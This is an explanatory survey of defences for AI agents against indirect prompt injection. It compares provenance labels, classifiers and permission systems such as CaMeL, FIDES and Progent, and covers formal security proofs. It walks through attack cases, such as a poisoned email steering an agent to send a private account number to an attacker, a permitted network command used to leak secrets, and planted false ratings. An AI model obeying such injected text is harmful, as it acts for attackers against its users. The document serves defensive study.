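# Can provenance labels, classifiers and permissions together secure AI agents that act on outside information?

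## How outside information can take over an agent, and what "secure" could mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools (programs that search the web, open a mailbox, change a file or send a payment) and reading what they return. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email or publish a web page. Content is untrusted if neither the agent's operator nor its user wrote it or vouched for it. An attacker can plant text in untrusted content that steers the agent into acting for the attacker. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

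Developers defend against it with labels that record where information came from, classifiers that look for malicious content, and permissions that limit what the agent can do. The argument for combining them is that each has weaknesses another might cover. Whether the combination secures an agent depends on how agents work, what the attacker can do, and how "secure" is defined.

### The working loop

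*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and agents generally share the same core process. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as a sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that language models process, and produces more tokens that either answer the user or request a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and gives the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces an answer.

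The appending matters for security because it puts a stranger's email into the same text as the user's request. The software marks each item with a role, such as system, developer or user, and some roles outrank others. But these marks are also just tokens in the sequence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage is written, even when that conflicts with the passage's role tag.

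Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a simple example. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task does not need. The email comes from an attacker who wants the account number. If the model treats part of the email as an instruction, the agent uses the web tool to send the number to the attacker's server. This can happen without any software malfunction, because the agent runs an available tool when the model calls it.

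Users often want an agent to act on what an email contains, so forbidding this altogether would block tasks they asked for. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who wants the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Here a stranger's text is supposed to determine what the agent does. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue more generally that deleting the same file can be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and what the user was trying to do, so the text of the request is not enough to tell which.

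### The comparison with SQL injection

The security company Preamble privately reported the flaw now called prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name that September, after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would drop a translation task to follow a command in the text it was meant to translate. In those early cases the attacker typed directly into the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead leave text where a model would later retrieve it. The researchers built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could read and send email, and a single poisoned email made it pass the attack on to the user's contacts. They also steered Microsoft's Bing Chat through the contents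 of a web page. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but gave no success rates, and the effect on code completion weakened considerably inside larger programs.

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) compared the flaw to SQL injection, and the comparison is still in use. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of commands, so a visitor can enter a command where the program expects a name, and the database may run it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database never parses that input as a command, whatever it contains. Willison hoped language models could have a similar separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023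 he added that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

The remedy for SQL injection works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that there is neither data nor instruction inside the model; "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into using on his behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can fix this one, and he advises designers to limit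 the damage instead. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, took much the same view in a June 2026 talk, which Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

Even reliably separating instructions from data would solve only part of the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and two security groups, notes that hostile data can do harm even when the agent doesn't mistake it for an instruction. For instance, an agent making a payment the user ordered could send the money to a false account number it read in an invoice.

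### The attacker

People often disagree about whether a defence works because they assume different attackers, so the literature has settled on a fairly standard threat model. Narisetty and colleagues, of the security vendor LaunchSafe, set it out. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, such as an inbox or a web page. He is an adaptive attacker, meaning that he knows the system's design, including its defences, and revises his attack in response to them. He cannot alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules. The threat model also assumes that the operator's instructions and whatever the user types are trustworthy. The assumption about user input is weaker than it looks, since users paste in text from elsewhere.

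*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, so its security argument has to hold whatever the model does. The argument relies instead on the operating system, the written policy, any labels and the machinery that tracks them, and a monitor. The monitor is ordinary program code outside the model that checks each tool call against labels and permissions and allows or denies it. On this view, an attack that takes over the model but gets no forbidden call past the monitor has failed.

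Authors make different assumptions about what an attacker knows and what an attacker can observe, and either difference can change whether an agent counts as secure. Siu and colleagues suppose that attackers typically cannot see the exact security policy, whereas Narisetty and colleagues suppose that they can. The second assumption is safer, and an agent shown to be secure under the first may not be secure under the second. Dongol shows why it matters what the attacker can observe, using an agent that may send only a reply whose exact contents Alice has approved. An attacker tries to have a secret sent in place of the reply, but the monitor stops every message that differs from the approved one, so someone who sees only the messages learns nothing. If the secret happens to be identical to the reply, however, the message leaves one step early. An attacker who can time the message then learns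 that the two match, so the agent is not secure against that attacker.

### Labels, classifiers and permissions

A provenance label is a tag, kept outside the model's text, that records where a piece of data came from and how far it may be trusted or shared. Labels are used to protect integrity, which means that untrusted parties do not determine an action, and confidentiality, which means that private data does not reach them. In Alice's case, the email would be labeled "untrusted" and the account number "private", and a rule could block sending private data anywhere once untrusted text had entered the prompt. The attacker cannot change the label through what he writes in the email, because the label is not part of that text. However, nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs shaped which part of a model's output, so when the model combines sources, a cautious system gives the output all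 the labels of everything the model has read. Before long, everything is labeled both untrusted and private. Useful work then requires endorsement, an explicit decision by a user or a rule to treat untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. The research systems CaMeL and FIDES both use tags of this general kind.

A classifier is a learned model that judges whether content or a proposed action is malicious. It can screen what the agent reads or what the agent is about to do. Nobody has to describe every possible attack in advance, but the classifier may block a legitimate instruction that looks like an attack or pass an attack unlike those in its training data. If it is itself a language model reading the attacker's text, the attacker can try to mislead it as well as the agent. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison made the standard security engineer's complaint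 that if a protection works in 99% of cases, someone will eventually find a case where it fails.

A permission is a rule that specifies which tool calls an agent may make, and with which arguments. Progent, another research system, enforces such rules. If Alice's agent had not had permission to fetch web pages while summarising, the attack would have failed even if the email had completely taken over the model. But the person or program that writes the permissions can make mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data out but exempted one harmless-looking network command, which an attack used to leak secrets. This was an attack within permissions, meaning one that reaches its goal using only actions the monitor allows. Some of these attacks exploit a careless rule,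 but others use actions the task needs, so rules that blocked those actions would also block the task.

### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Two numbers recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios after a stated number of attempts, in which the attacker's goal is reached. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with the defence switched on. Many studies take their versions of these measures from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with 97 user tasks in simulated email, chat, banking and travel applications. Pairing user tasks with attackers' goals yields 629 security cases. After each run, ordinary program code checks the state of the simulated applications to see whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. The designers avoided using a language model as judge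 because an attack that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *AgentDojo* measures utility both with and without an attack, and an agent can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Neither attack success rate nor utility means much alone, since a monitor that denies every call has an attack success rate of zero and a utility near zero. The attack success rate against the same defence also depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an adaptive attack on coding agents. The success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the formula 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ would give about 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The actual rate rises more slowly, presumably because attacks are far less likely to succeed in some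 scenarios than in others. An attack success rate also treats a misdirected calendar entry the same as an emptied bank account. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) addresses this by weighting each success by its severity.

### What "jointly secure" could mean

People who call a combination of defences secure may be making any of three different claims. The strongest is that no forbidden action occurs, whatever the model does. Supporting this claim requires a proof and good reason to think that the deployed software meets the proof's assumptions, above all that every tool call passes through the monitor. Testing is not enough, because a benchmark covers only known attacks and others may still succeed.

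A proof also needs an exact definition of what is forbidden. The classical definition for confidentiality is noninterference, which requires that an attacker see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the user's secrets. Dongol objects that this rules out useful agents. For example, an assistant that Alice has told to answer meeting requests with her availability will disclose her calendar to strangers, including attackers. He proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but a model that never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use injection to tell two values of the secret apart, the attacker could also tell them apart with the reference agent. By this definition, an attacker who tricks the assistant into sending the calendar gains nothing, since an honest meeting request would have produced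 the same result. But the agent is insecure if an attacker can make it send a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent do so.

This repair is sensible but partial, because it concerns only leaks. It does not cover an injection that deletes Alice's files without telling the attacker anything. Siu and colleagues set broader requirements. The agent must pursue an authorised objective, each action must serve that objective, instructions must come from authenticated sources, and data flows must respect access rights. Checking all this exactly would require, among other things, a function that identifies which input caused the model to act, and they grant that a perfect one may not exist. Proofs about real systems therefore cover narrower, written policies, but do not establish whether those policies capture what the user wanted.

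A more modest claim is that a specified kind of attacker succeeds at a low, measured rate. Experiments can support this if they report what the attacker knew, how many attempts he made and how well the agent still did its tasks. The result applies only to the model and attacks tested. As Willison noted, a new version of the model may interpret prompts differently, so the testing has to be repeated. Classifiers usually support this kind of measured claim, even when they are part of a formal system. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) derives guarantees for rules that depend on fallible components. These guarantees are probabilities that hold only if the attacker cannot invalidate the assumed error rates, and an adaptive attacker will try to raise those rates.

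The remaining claim is that the losses are small enough to accept. Evidence for this has to come from use, by measuring how often attacks arrive, how many succeed, how much harm each one does, and how quickly someone notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service reads ten million emails a day, that one in 100,000 is hostile, and that 1% of the hostile ones succeed. That makes one successful attack a day, which is a nuisance if the agent only drafts replies but a serious failure if it moves money. David C reasons this way when he writes that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, and that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

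A combined defence will usually need more than one of these claims. A proof can cover the actions that the monitor's rules forbid. Attacks that stay within the agent's permissions use actions the rules allow, and for those actions the defence has at best a classifier with a measured error rate. Somebody has to decide whether that rate is tolerable for those particular actions.

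## How existing systems use labels, classifiers and permissions

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent each put a monitor between the model and its tools to check each tool call. CaMeL's monitor checks where each value in the call came from, FIDES's checks the labels on the call and its arguments, and Progent's checks only which tool the model is calling and the argument values. Classifiers usually check tool results as they enter the prompt.

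### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes splitting an agent between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's output under a name, so the privileged model can issue a command to display "email summary 1" without receiving its text.

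The split protects the plan but not the data used to carry it out. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts the DeepMind team's counterexample, in which a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and explains that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model must find the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows every step of the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

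CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a program that executes code step by step. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For example, if the user asks to send Bob a reminder at the address given in the latest email, the program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, and calls the email tool with that address as the recipient. The privileged model writes the whole program before the interpreter fetches anything, so nothing in the email can add another step.

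The interpreter tags every value as the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tags, one recording the value's sources and the other recording who may read it. Bob's address came from the email, so the interpreter records the email as one of its sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending email might require a recipient the user already trusts. If the recipient isn't trusted, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

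This tracking works because the interpreter handles all the data and the language is small. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL's programs cannot define their own functions, and the tags disappear once a value enters a model's conversation. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that each policy checks one call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule such as "close or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". A plan that lacks a required approval also fails only when it reaches the forbidden call, perhaps after a lot of work. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs and returns any violation to the planning model for repair.

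### FIDES and RTBAS

FIDES, a Microsoft system, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a pair of labels to every message, tool result and argument. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. This operation is the join, written ⊔. If an agent combines Alice's account number, which is trusted and secret, with a stranger's email, which is untrusted and public, the result is untrusted and secret:

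(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

Labels can also name people. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. When labels track integrity, the combined text's label lists everyone who could have written either document, because any of them could have influenced it.

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for checking a call before it runs. A consequential call, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the call and all its arguments are labelled trusted. A call that sends information goes ahead only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule does not by itself stop an injection, but it limits what an injection can leak.

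In a simple version of this system, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the monitor blocks every later call that needs a trusted context. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each part's label with the conversation's. It stores any part that would raise the conversation's label in a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name. The model can still pass that name to a tool, and the software substitutes the contents, with their own label, just before the call. A policy can then require that the model chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, while letting the message text come from an untrusted web page.

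When the planning model needs to know something about the hidden content, it can ask a quarantined model a question and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text. The software forces the answer into that form and records the form in the label. Because a yes or no carries only one bit of information, a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence, which is a kind of endorsement. Costa and colleagues left the forced answer formats out of the version they ran on the AgentDojo benchmark, where most tasks did not need them, so their experiments did not test them.

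*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the spread of labels by removing text from the prompt. The system divides the conversation into labelled regions. Before each step, a screener predicts which regions the step depends on. The software joins the labels of those regions and blanks out every region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The model then chooses its next tool call using only the remaining text. If the joined label breaks the rule for that tool, the user has to confirm the call.

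Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that judges relevance, and the other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, a measure of how strongly each piece of input affects the output. The second had a test accuracy of 81%, which would be poor for a security check, but the screener does not decide what is safe. If it overlooks a region with a more restrictive label, the software hides that region from the model, so it cannot influence the call. A mistake therefore either leads to an unnecessary confirmation or hides information that the task needed.

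### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions but no provenance labels. Its permissions are rules that allow or forbid a tool call when the arguments meet stated conditions. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to one named person. The monitor applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. When a call is blocked, the model receives an error message and can try something else. An organisation can also set fixed rules for all tasks, which override task-specific rules.

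Nobody can write new rules by hand for every request, so a language model (the policy model) drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that the task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model proposes restricting messages to that name. One of the recent emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which might fool the policy model into proposing to allow that too.

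Progent therefore compares every proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, the question is whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can be satisfied, determines exactly whether the new policy allows anything the old one did not. If it doesn't, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, either by a person or through a setting chosen in advance. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so approving them by hand would take little effort.

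The solver can determine whether a proposal adds permissions, but not whether the user would want them. In the example, the three tools for the to-do list and the permission to forward the inbox are both expansions that came from an email, and the approver has to tell them apart. In most of their experiments, Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so refused expansions do not explain the low attack success rates they report there.

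The rules can also be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, which people find hard to write. Even a correct rule about a value's form does not show where the value came from. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a false flight code planted in a hotel listing, which can pass a rule that checks only the tool and the format. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

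### Classifiers, marking and resistance training

Other defences try to keep hostile text from misleading the model. One is to mark outside text within the prompt. For example, the software might wrap each tool result in delimiters and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. The model may follow those instructions anyway. It may also ignore instructions the user wants it to follow, such as some of the instructions in an email the user has asked it to act on.

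Resistance training, used in systems such as StruQ and SecAlign, changes a model's weights so that the model gives priority to legitimate instructions. This lowers the chance that an injection succeeds, but it puts no fixed limit on which tools a misled model can call. The model may also learn to disregard outside requests that the user wanted it to act on. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that most enterprises use closed models that they cannot retrain, so many organisations cannot use this method.

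Classifiers that look for injections usually read tool results before the agent does. Shi and colleagues tested three of them on AgentDojo and found many false positives and false negatives, which they attributed to differences between the benchmark and the classifiers' training data. One of the three stops the whole task when it detects an injection, so a false alarm about a harmless email keeps the agent from finishing the user's task.

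An attack may also contain no instruction for a classifier to detect. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a user who wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. The platform supplies the ratings, but restaurants write their own descriptive tags, and one restaurant uses its tags to claim a higher rating than it has. The agent accepts the claim and orders there. A second classifier that checks the order does not flag it, because the user asked to order from the top-rated restaurant.

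Their system uses a language model as a classifier and gives it provenance information: who controls each field and what the field is supposed to contain. The model flags text that goes beyond the field's purpose or contradicts a more trusted source, so it can catch the false rating without having to find a command. It can still make mistakes. In their tests, the software deleted each flagged unit whole, so one false positive could deprive the agent of an entire email.

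*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes SARA, a system whose classifier checks whether a tool result suggests an action, without judging whether the suggestion is malicious. If the result does suggest an action, SARA fully reviews later calls that have real effects and allows them only if the user's request and the record of earlier authorised steps support them. A false alarm from the classifier therefore leads to more checking instead of deleted content, although the review also involves judgments about meaning and can be wrong.

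### How much one label covers

A single label for the whole session is the easiest to manage but blocks the most legitimate work. Smaller units are harder to define inside a prompt, where text from several sources runs together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages or between text from different web addresses. RTBAS uses regions defined this way.

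Labels on single values, as in CaMeL and FIDES, can be more exact because ordinary code moves the values and can record every step. This precision is lost when a language model reads several values and writes a new one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, mentions a newer system, NeuroTaint, that is designed to track influence through the model as well as through the code around it.

The next question is what a value may be used for. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, take the case of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The web page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. Their system, PACT, gives each argument of each tool a role. Targets, commands and credentials need trusted sources, while content can come from anywhere. Each value carries its set of sources O,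 its trust level τ and any unmet conditions B. When values combine, the system merges these cautiously:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

Combining data can therefore never make it more trusted or erase where it came from.

PACT differs less from CaMeL and FIDES than Fan and colleagues suggest when they describe those systems as judging whole calls. CaMeL's policies can inspect each argument's tags, and Costa and colleagues describe a rule that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. However, the policies in their FIDES experiments did not check arguments separately. PACT adds a standard set of roles and a way to generate the rules from tool descriptions.

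"Untrusted" can still be too broad a label when a task uses several untrusted sources. In the flight example, both the flight search and the hotel search return outside data, but only the flight search should supply a flight code. Wang and colleagues' system, AuthGraph, has a model write down in advance which tool should supply each important argument. This model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. When the agent tries to book, the software looks for the flight code in the flight search's results and blocks the booking if the code is not there. This check does not help if the attacker has corrupted the flight search itself, a case Wang and colleagues exclude.

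The right source for a value can also depend on the request. One user might give a payment recipient's details directly, while another asks the agent to take them from a colleague's message. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model read the request and set a source rule for each sensitive argument before the agent reads any outside content. The rule might require a value to appear in the request itself, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the user's own protected records. The monitor then checks for an exact match. Exact matching works for addresses and account numbers, but text the agent composes and figures it calculates may not appear in any source, so the rule has to leave such arguments unchecked or reject them.

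### A meeting request, layer by layer

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Read this email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The email is from a stranger who proposes a meeting on Friday at three. Published systems don't share a single way of combining the defences above, but their designs show what each layer could contribute here.

A classifier would screen the email first. Even a legitimate meeting request contains a stranger's request for action, so a classifier trained to detect outside instructions could easily flag it as an attack, which would end the task. If the classifier misses a hostile email, the remaining layers have to limit the damage.

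The labels then mark the body of the email as untrusted. If an ordinary planning model reads it, the strict rule blocks the calendar call, because the model chose that call in an untrusted context. Hiding the email in a variable removes that obstacle but leaves the model unable to tell whether there is a meeting to add. Costa and colleagues work through almost the same task, with three emails instead of one, and FIDES would handle it as follows:

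1. The planning model fetches the emails, and the software hides their contents in a variable.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether they include a meeting request, and allows only a yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the event details into a second variable.
5. It calls the calendar tool with the second variable, without seeing what that contains.

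Even this breaks the strict rule, because the yes or no in step 3 came from untrusted text. The user or developer has to adopt a looser policy that accepts one untrusted bit and lets untrusted details fill in the calendar entry. With those two endorsements, the stranger determines whether an event appears, when it takes place and who is listed as a participant, but he cannot make the planning model choose a different tool. If the planning model had instead offered a list of actions, such as scheduling, replying or forwarding, his email could have influenced which one it chose.

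CaMeL could express this task as a program with an "if" statement, because the user's request names the condition and the action. Its policy could then require the user to approve the participants, because they came from the email. A request such as "do whatever this email says" is much harder to plan this way, because the planning model would have to write the program without access to the email's contents.

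Permissions limit the damage if the other layers fail. A Progent policy written from the request alone could allow the agent to read the email and create an event, and nothing else. An injected instruction to forward the inbox would then fail. But the policy could not specify the right date in advance. After the agent had read the email, Progent's policy model could restrict the event to the date given there, but the stranger would still have chosen that date.

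Attacks that stay within the agent's permissions remain possible, such as adding a bogus meeting to the user's calendar. Much of this risk is inherent in the task, since anyone can send an ordinary invitation to a meeting that will never happen. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* makes a useful distinction between outside data that fills in a task the user has authorised and outside data that adds to it. A meeting date in an email fills in the task, but a request in the same email to forward a report adds to it, and the user's original instruction gives no reason to allow that.

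### Who endorses, and how broadly

A system that never allows endorsement will refuse some honest requests. Ma and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to pay an electricity bill using the instructions in the bill. ROPE refused the payment, although there was no attack, because the account number appeared only in the bill and ROPE could not distinguish it from one an attacker might have substituted.

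An endorsement can be narrow. PACT lets a trusted procedure approve a value for one role and lift one restriction. The value keeps its provenance record, and the approval does not carry over to other roles. ROPE endorses a source when the user names it, but only if the platform can authenticate it. FIDES can endorse a value based on its type, as with the yes-or-no answer.

The endorser is often the user. CaMeL may prompt the user about an unknown recipient, RTBAS about a call with the wrong label, and Progent about expanding permissions. These prompts let agents complete tasks that fixed rules would block, but people who see too many of them start to approve everything. The CaMeL paper lists this fatigue among the system's limitations, and Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Endorsement is one of the places where a system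 relaxes its own guarantee, and Garby and colleagues (2026) argue in *The LLMbda Calculus* that reviewers should look hardest at such places.

### Who assigns the first label

All label-based checks start from someone's decision about what to trust. Joins carry that decision forward but cannot correct it. If a developer marks a stranger's email as trusted, everything the agent derives from it and other trusted data is also labeled trusted, and even a bug-free monitor will allow the attacker's call. If the developer marks a reliable database as untrusted, the monitor blocks legitimate work or asks the user about it.

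The effect of a missing label depends on the system's default. RTBAS treats unlabelled regions as public and trusted, so an omission can create a vulnerability. PACT treats external data as untrusted by default and applies strict rules when a tool's specification is missing. ROPE treats a whole file or web page as untrusted if it cannot trace that file or page to an authenticated source. These stricter defaults are safer, but they make users' tasks fail more often when labelling is poor.

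The developer of the agent or tool usually has to supply the labels. Zhong and colleagues assume that correct labels are available and acknowledge that providing them will probably burden developers. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that tool responses rarely identify who produced each part. For example, a browser tool may merge an article, its advertisements and its readers' comments into one block of text. Kariyappa and colleagues want tool developers to publish the missing information alongside each tool's response format, but for their own tests they had to construct it from documentation and sample responses.

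Existing security mechanisms can supply some labels. An email system can authenticate a sender's address, and a bank can separate the transaction details it generates from the description that a payer writes. But an authenticated sender may not be trustworthy, so ROPE also requires the user to have named the source. An agent can also undermine a label by copying an untrusted account number into a trusted address book, because later reads will return the number as trusted. Ma and colleagues therefore require checks on what an agent writes into such records. Zhong and colleagues warn of the same problem with secrets, which can lose their label if an agent sends them in a message and a second tool returns sent messages as public.

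Automatic labelling is not yet accurate enough to rely on alone. Fan and colleagues tested their labeller on 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. It assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance in 77.4% of cases. It gives uncertain cases the more cautious label, so some mistakes would only block useful work, but these figures do not show how many would let an attack through.

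The models that write source rules also differ in how often they loosen the defaults. Ma and colleagues compared several on 60 user tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 made 2 rules looser than the default and Gemini-3-Flash made 67 looser, while each made 16 stricter. A developer can discard every change that loosens a default, which limits the harm from a bad model but also blocks some sources that the user authorised.

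Experiments often avoid this difficulty. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. They did this to get a clear baseline, and it is a reasonable way to test whether the monitor enforces its rules. But the labels relied on knowing where the attacks would be, which a developer labelling a real mailbox would not know. Progent's rules do not depend on these labels, so they could still block a forbidden tool after a labelling mistake, but they would not stop an attacker's value from entering a call that the rules allow.

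## What has been proved about labels and permissions

If every label is correct, researchers can prove what a monitor guarantees, but the value of that guarantee depends on how they define security. The strictest common definition, noninterference, rules out almost every useful agent, so most of the work has gone into finding weaker definitions that still exclude the attacks people care about.

### Noninterference

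Let a stand for everything an attacker sends the agent, s for the user's secrets, and Obs(a, s) for everything the attacker then sees. The agent satisfies noninterference if, for every a and any two values s₁ and s₂ of the secrets,

Obs(a, s₁) = Obs(a, s₂)

In other words, the secrets don't affect what the attacker sees. Likewise, integrity means that changing only the untrusted inputs doesn't change the trusted results.

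Useful agents fail both. The assistant that sends strangers Alice's availability fails the first. An agent that adds a meeting proposed in an email fails the second, because the calendar then depends on a stranger's email, which is what the user wants. Costa and colleagues point out that under strict enforcement, the monitor would have to forbid every call with publicly visible effects after any tool call that might have read a secret. For example, an agent that had opened the user's mailbox could no longer search the web.

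The traditional remedy is declassification, in which a policy lists what the program may release. Dongol objects that someone has to write such a policy for each task, and that the policy describes what the agent may disclose but doesn't address the question of what an injection adds.

### Following the data but not the decisions

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps the agent might carry out, and let g be the function that describes what those steps do to the stored data. Write d₁ =ʟ d₂ if two data stores agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

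d₁ =ʟ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂)

So the same steps produce the same public data, whatever the secrets are. But the definition doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from which steps the agent chose. Suppose an agent sends a fixed "yes" if the user's bank balance is high and a fixed "no" if it is low. The agent satisfies the definition because neither message contains the balance, but anyone who reads the message learns whether the balance is high or low. Costa and colleagues knowingly accept this limitation, as the designers of web browsers and phone privacy tools did before them. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing and the size of network packets.

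Fan and colleagues prove a more modest result about PACT, that if the monitor allows a call, the provenance conditions it checked for that call hold whatever the agent does afterwards. The proof is short because the monitor's decision depends only on the history, the call and the rules for that tool, and later steps cannot change the record of a value the agent has already used. The guarantee is useful for payments and other calls that nobody can undo. It does not show that the labels or the rules were right.

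### Labels on every value

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a much stronger theorem in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which an agent is a program and every value carries a label. The conversation with the model also has a label, which is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to the model. If the model replies with code, the code runs under that label, so nothing it computes can be more trusted or more public than the conversation it came from. When an "if" depends on a secret, the interpreter also treats whatever the program does inside it as secret. Programs can copy or clear a conversation, so a developer can write a CaMeL-style quarantine as ordinary code.

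Stating the theorem takes some care, because the model's replies are random and because a failed label check stops the run. Whether the run stops may itself depend on a secret. Fix an observer who can see everything labelled m or below, and take two starting points that look the same to him. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the first and second lead to a result he sees as q. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. Ordinary probabilistic noninterference would require μ = ν. Garby and colleagues require only that μ and ν be compatible, meaning that there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

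μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q

They call this termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, and they prove it for every program in the language without endorsement and every level m.

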